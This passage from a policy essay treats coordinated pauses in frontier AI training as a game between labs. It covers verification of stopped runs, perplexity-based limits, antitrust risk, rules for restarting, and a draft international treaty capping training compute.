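The best known of them was Anthropic's promise to pause alone, which was in its Responsible Scaling Policy until the company dropped it in February 2026. If rivals believed the promise, they could be almost certain that Anthropic would stop if its models became too capable for its safety procedures. That certainty would have helped them stop too if the race was a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma they could have kept going and taken Anthropic's customers.

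The revision made Anthropic's promise easier to believe, because the company now has to delay only while it is ahead and so would lose less by keeping its word. But the promise is also less useful to rely on, since a rival can end Anthropic's obligation to pause by catching up. A rival that wanted Anthropic to stay paused would have some reason to hold back, but it couldn't be sure what would end the pause, because Anthropic decides whether it is ahead and can't see the models that others keep private.

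### Who can see that a run has stopped?

After OpenAI's August halt, Yicai, a Chinese business news service, reported that people online were asking what evidence outsiders could see. Some wondered whether other laboratories would start citing safety whenever a training run went badly. Several kinds of verification could help, but they check different things.

| Method | What it can show about a stopped run | What it can miss |
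|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the company | That the named run has stopped, and probably why | A run at a site they don't know about; a decision to resume next week |
| Periodic outside auditors | That the company has the controls it describes | A run that restarts between visits |
| Watching power use from outside | That a data centre is busy or idle | Whether busy chips are training a model or serving customers |
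| Inspectors or devices at the chips | How much computing goes into training | Chips that nobody has located; better training methods |

Amodei's September essay proposed the first of these. Each company would give a team of outsiders, such as the evaluation group METR, ongoing access like that of its own employees. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei calls this the key step in making any promise about pacing verifiable. Anthropic adopted the proposal without waiting for anyone else. Amodei wrote in his second essay that its evaluators had begun work by the end of November. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) appears under a banner announcing a pilot towards similar evaluations at OpenAI.

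Evaluators with an employee's access could look up which jobs the company's computers were running and ask engineers why one had stopped. They could also find out whether the run Anthropic delayed in November would have been ready to start, which rivals couldn't determine. How much this helps depends on how likely the evaluators are to find a hidden run.

Suppose B is 60 percent sure that A has really stopped. If evaluators would catch a secret run 80 percent of the time and they report finding none, B's confidence should rise to 88 percent. If an occasional auditor would catch one only 20 percent of the time, a clean report raises it to 65 percent, just short of the two-thirds B needs in the stag hunt. Good evaluators also reduce the gain from continuing alone, because a developer that expects to be caught within days can't build much of a lead.

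A rival benefits only from what the evaluators are allowed to publish. If the same team worked inside every company, it could confirm all their halts in one public statement, and no developer would have to wonder what the others had heard. If each company chose its own evaluators, a company would have to judge how strict a rival's evaluators were and guess how other companies judged them. Very quick reports could undermine a plan for everyone to halt on the same day, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

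The second row of the table is closer to what the US government has arranged. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

Officials and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same, according to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026). Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) gives January dates for control standards and board reviews. The accord is voluntary, and a company that misses a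 deadline faces no penalty.

A shared deadline is a sensible way to get rivals to act, because nobody has to go first and anyone can see on 1 January who has not hired an auditor. But the accord's commitments cover how well companies control their models, not how fast they train them. An auditor could truthfully report that a company had excellent controls and was training at full speed. The accord may slightly raise rivals' trust in one another, but it changes the payoffs very little.

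Chip monitoring would have to distinguish training from serving customers, because companies keep selling their products during a pause. A data centre that has stopped training may be as busy as before, with its chips now answering customers' questions. Monitoring would probably have the most trouble with reinforcement learning, the stage that OpenAI and Anthropic halted in the summer, because a model in that stage spends much of its time producing answers for grading, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

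### A line that everyone can see

If developers agree to stop before their models become too dangerous, they also need to agree on the point at which to stop. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can keep to a limit without negotiating if the limit is simple and conspicuous. His example was poison gas. Two armies can both understand "no gas", but with "some gas" they would have to guess how much, where and against whom. The players in the canteen game lost most of their money for a similar reason. Nothing marked the time at which both should switch to the office.

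On 22 November Pachocki suggested a line based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, a pretrained model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens.

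OpenAI measures this on its own computer code, which it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of roughly 2.7) for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 (roughly 2.1) when models began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.7, where the model is about as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss.

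He proposed that developers commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI. His example was a successor to current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, built on this proposal. They want the limits to loosen as safety methods improve, and they argue that shared rules would keep cautious laboratories from falling behind. But they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies stay within it or what would happen to a company that crossed it, as Constantin noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

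Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But he thinks loss is a poor basis for a limit, though an excellent research tool, partly because each company measures it on different code.

Even on the same text, the companies' scores might not be comparable. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's software cuts text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 300. A company that divides the passage into 300 tokens has a loss of 1 per token, while one that divides it into 400 has a loss of 0.75 and appears much closer to any limit. The companies could fix this by measuring loss per character on a text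 that an outside body kept secret from all of them.

A harder problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index of capabilities and o1 scores 142.5. The difference came from later training. Kaplan warns that if developers capped pretraining alone, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

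Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores in OpenAI's figures, though they were released almost three years apart. This suggests that a limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have left nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025 untouched. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open-weight models of a given perplexity improve 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight models do. If that holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov doubts we can assume, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, and a rival that expected a pause would be disappointed.

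A cap on computing power would be easier for outsiders to check, because they can count chips and the hours they run. But developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power, which is why one METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz prefers to base the limit on perplexity. The better a measure tracks what models can do, the more outsiders have to rely on the company to report it. For a joint pause, I expect a crude limit that everyone can check to work better than an accurate one that each company measures for itself.

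Still, the exchange of curves was a small success. Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's scores "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Kaplan published Anthropic's twelve days later, saying he was "responding in kind". None of the year's halts in training got such a clear reply from a rival. But Mowshowitz had publicly urged Anthropic to publish, so Kaplan may also have been answering critics. A lab also gives up far less by publishing a curve than by halting training for a month.

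### When restraint looks like collusion

American competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Google agreed to delay their next models, customers would wait longer for better products, and a court might treat the agreement much like one between two manufacturers to cut production. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination that would help with pacing are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

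Antitrust law allows a company to pause by itself or after seeing a rival do so, but a company that offers its rival a deal, even in public, risks a case against it. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought one against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had told investors on a call that Valassis would stop undercutting its only rival if the rival did the same. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled. A chief executive who announced "we will pause if Google does" would have a much better motive, but the company's lawyers would surely consider the Valassis case.

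So the most useful kind of announcement also carries the most legal risk. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan, or Congress could exempt safety agreements. A law that limited everyone's training would avoid the problem. It would also reduce the gain from continuing to train while others pause, since a developer that did so would be breaking the law, not just a promise.

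### Who decides when to start again?

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers could cross the first limit once they had a good enough way to monitor their models. A company that thought it had found one would want to restart, and its rivals would have a reason to find fault with the method until they caught up.

If each company decides for itself when to restart, the pause lasts only until the most optimistic one does. Suppose the new safeguards are inadequate, and each of four companies has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving them. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one restarts is 34 percent. If three of the four have to agree, the chance of restarting by mistake falls below half a percent. But three companies could then keep a fourth from using safeguards that did work, perhaps because it was ahead of them.

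A fixed end date avoids the argument, but in a prisoner's dilemma it makes the pause unravel. Nobody can punish cheating in the last month, so both developers cheat then. Knowing this, they have no reason to hold back in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. This doesn't happen in a stag hunt, where each developer is content to stay stopped to the end if the other does.

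Developers outside the agreement give those inside it another reason to restart early. The 1963 test ban treaty dealt with this problem by letting any party leave on three months' notice if events put its supreme interests at risk. A similar clause would let companies resume if an outsider came within, say, two months of catching up. It would reduce what companies could lose by signing, but it would also give every signatory an excuse to restart, since outsiders' progress is hard to measure.

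### A worked example of a treaty

Researchers have tried to write rules that would address all of this at once. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. A much more detailed draft came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. That draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a halt led by the United States and China that might last for decades.

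The proposal would limit the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, required. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Companies could keep using the models they already had.

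To enforce this, governments would find existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to keep them in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their rated speed, they would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one, so a small hidden cluster would pose little danger at first.

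Inspectors would have physical access to the chips until engineers had built reliable monitoring into them. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary registration would be enough, because each country would assume the other was hiding chips. They also think remote checks are too easy to evade when nobody knows where the chips are.

Better algorithms would gradually make these limits less effective. The computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, few enough that its developer wouldn't need permission. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable. They would check compliance by interviewing the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do such work, which is far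 more intrusive than counting chips.

The inspections are meant to raise each side's confidence in the other toward the belief threshold, and sanctions would reduce the gain from cheating. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States halted alone, and that someone else would catch up in a couple of years if both countries halted. They propose restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stay out and, as a last resort, disrupting dangerous projects there. These measures protect members from being overtaken by outsiders, but they could also start a serious conflict.

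The draft is weaker on how the halt would end. Its suggested conditions include years of success in solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods work, but the members would have to agree on when these conditions had been met. Scher and colleagues concede that inspections could leak secrets, that governments could misuse the monitoring, and that the United States would give up its lead. They see no political will for the full agreement yet, and suggest building up to it from modest steps such as sharing information.

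The plan may also be partly out of date. Its limits apply mainly to training because it assumes the world stops before anyone has built AI that can do much of the work of improving AI. If someone has already built such AI, governments would also need to control how people use models, according to the plan. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that this kind of self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry.

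Even a working treaty would depend on what its members expected of one another. Scher and colleagues warn that leaders might have to weigh the risk that a secret project would succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A false rumour of such a project could end the halt if each government believed that the others believed it.
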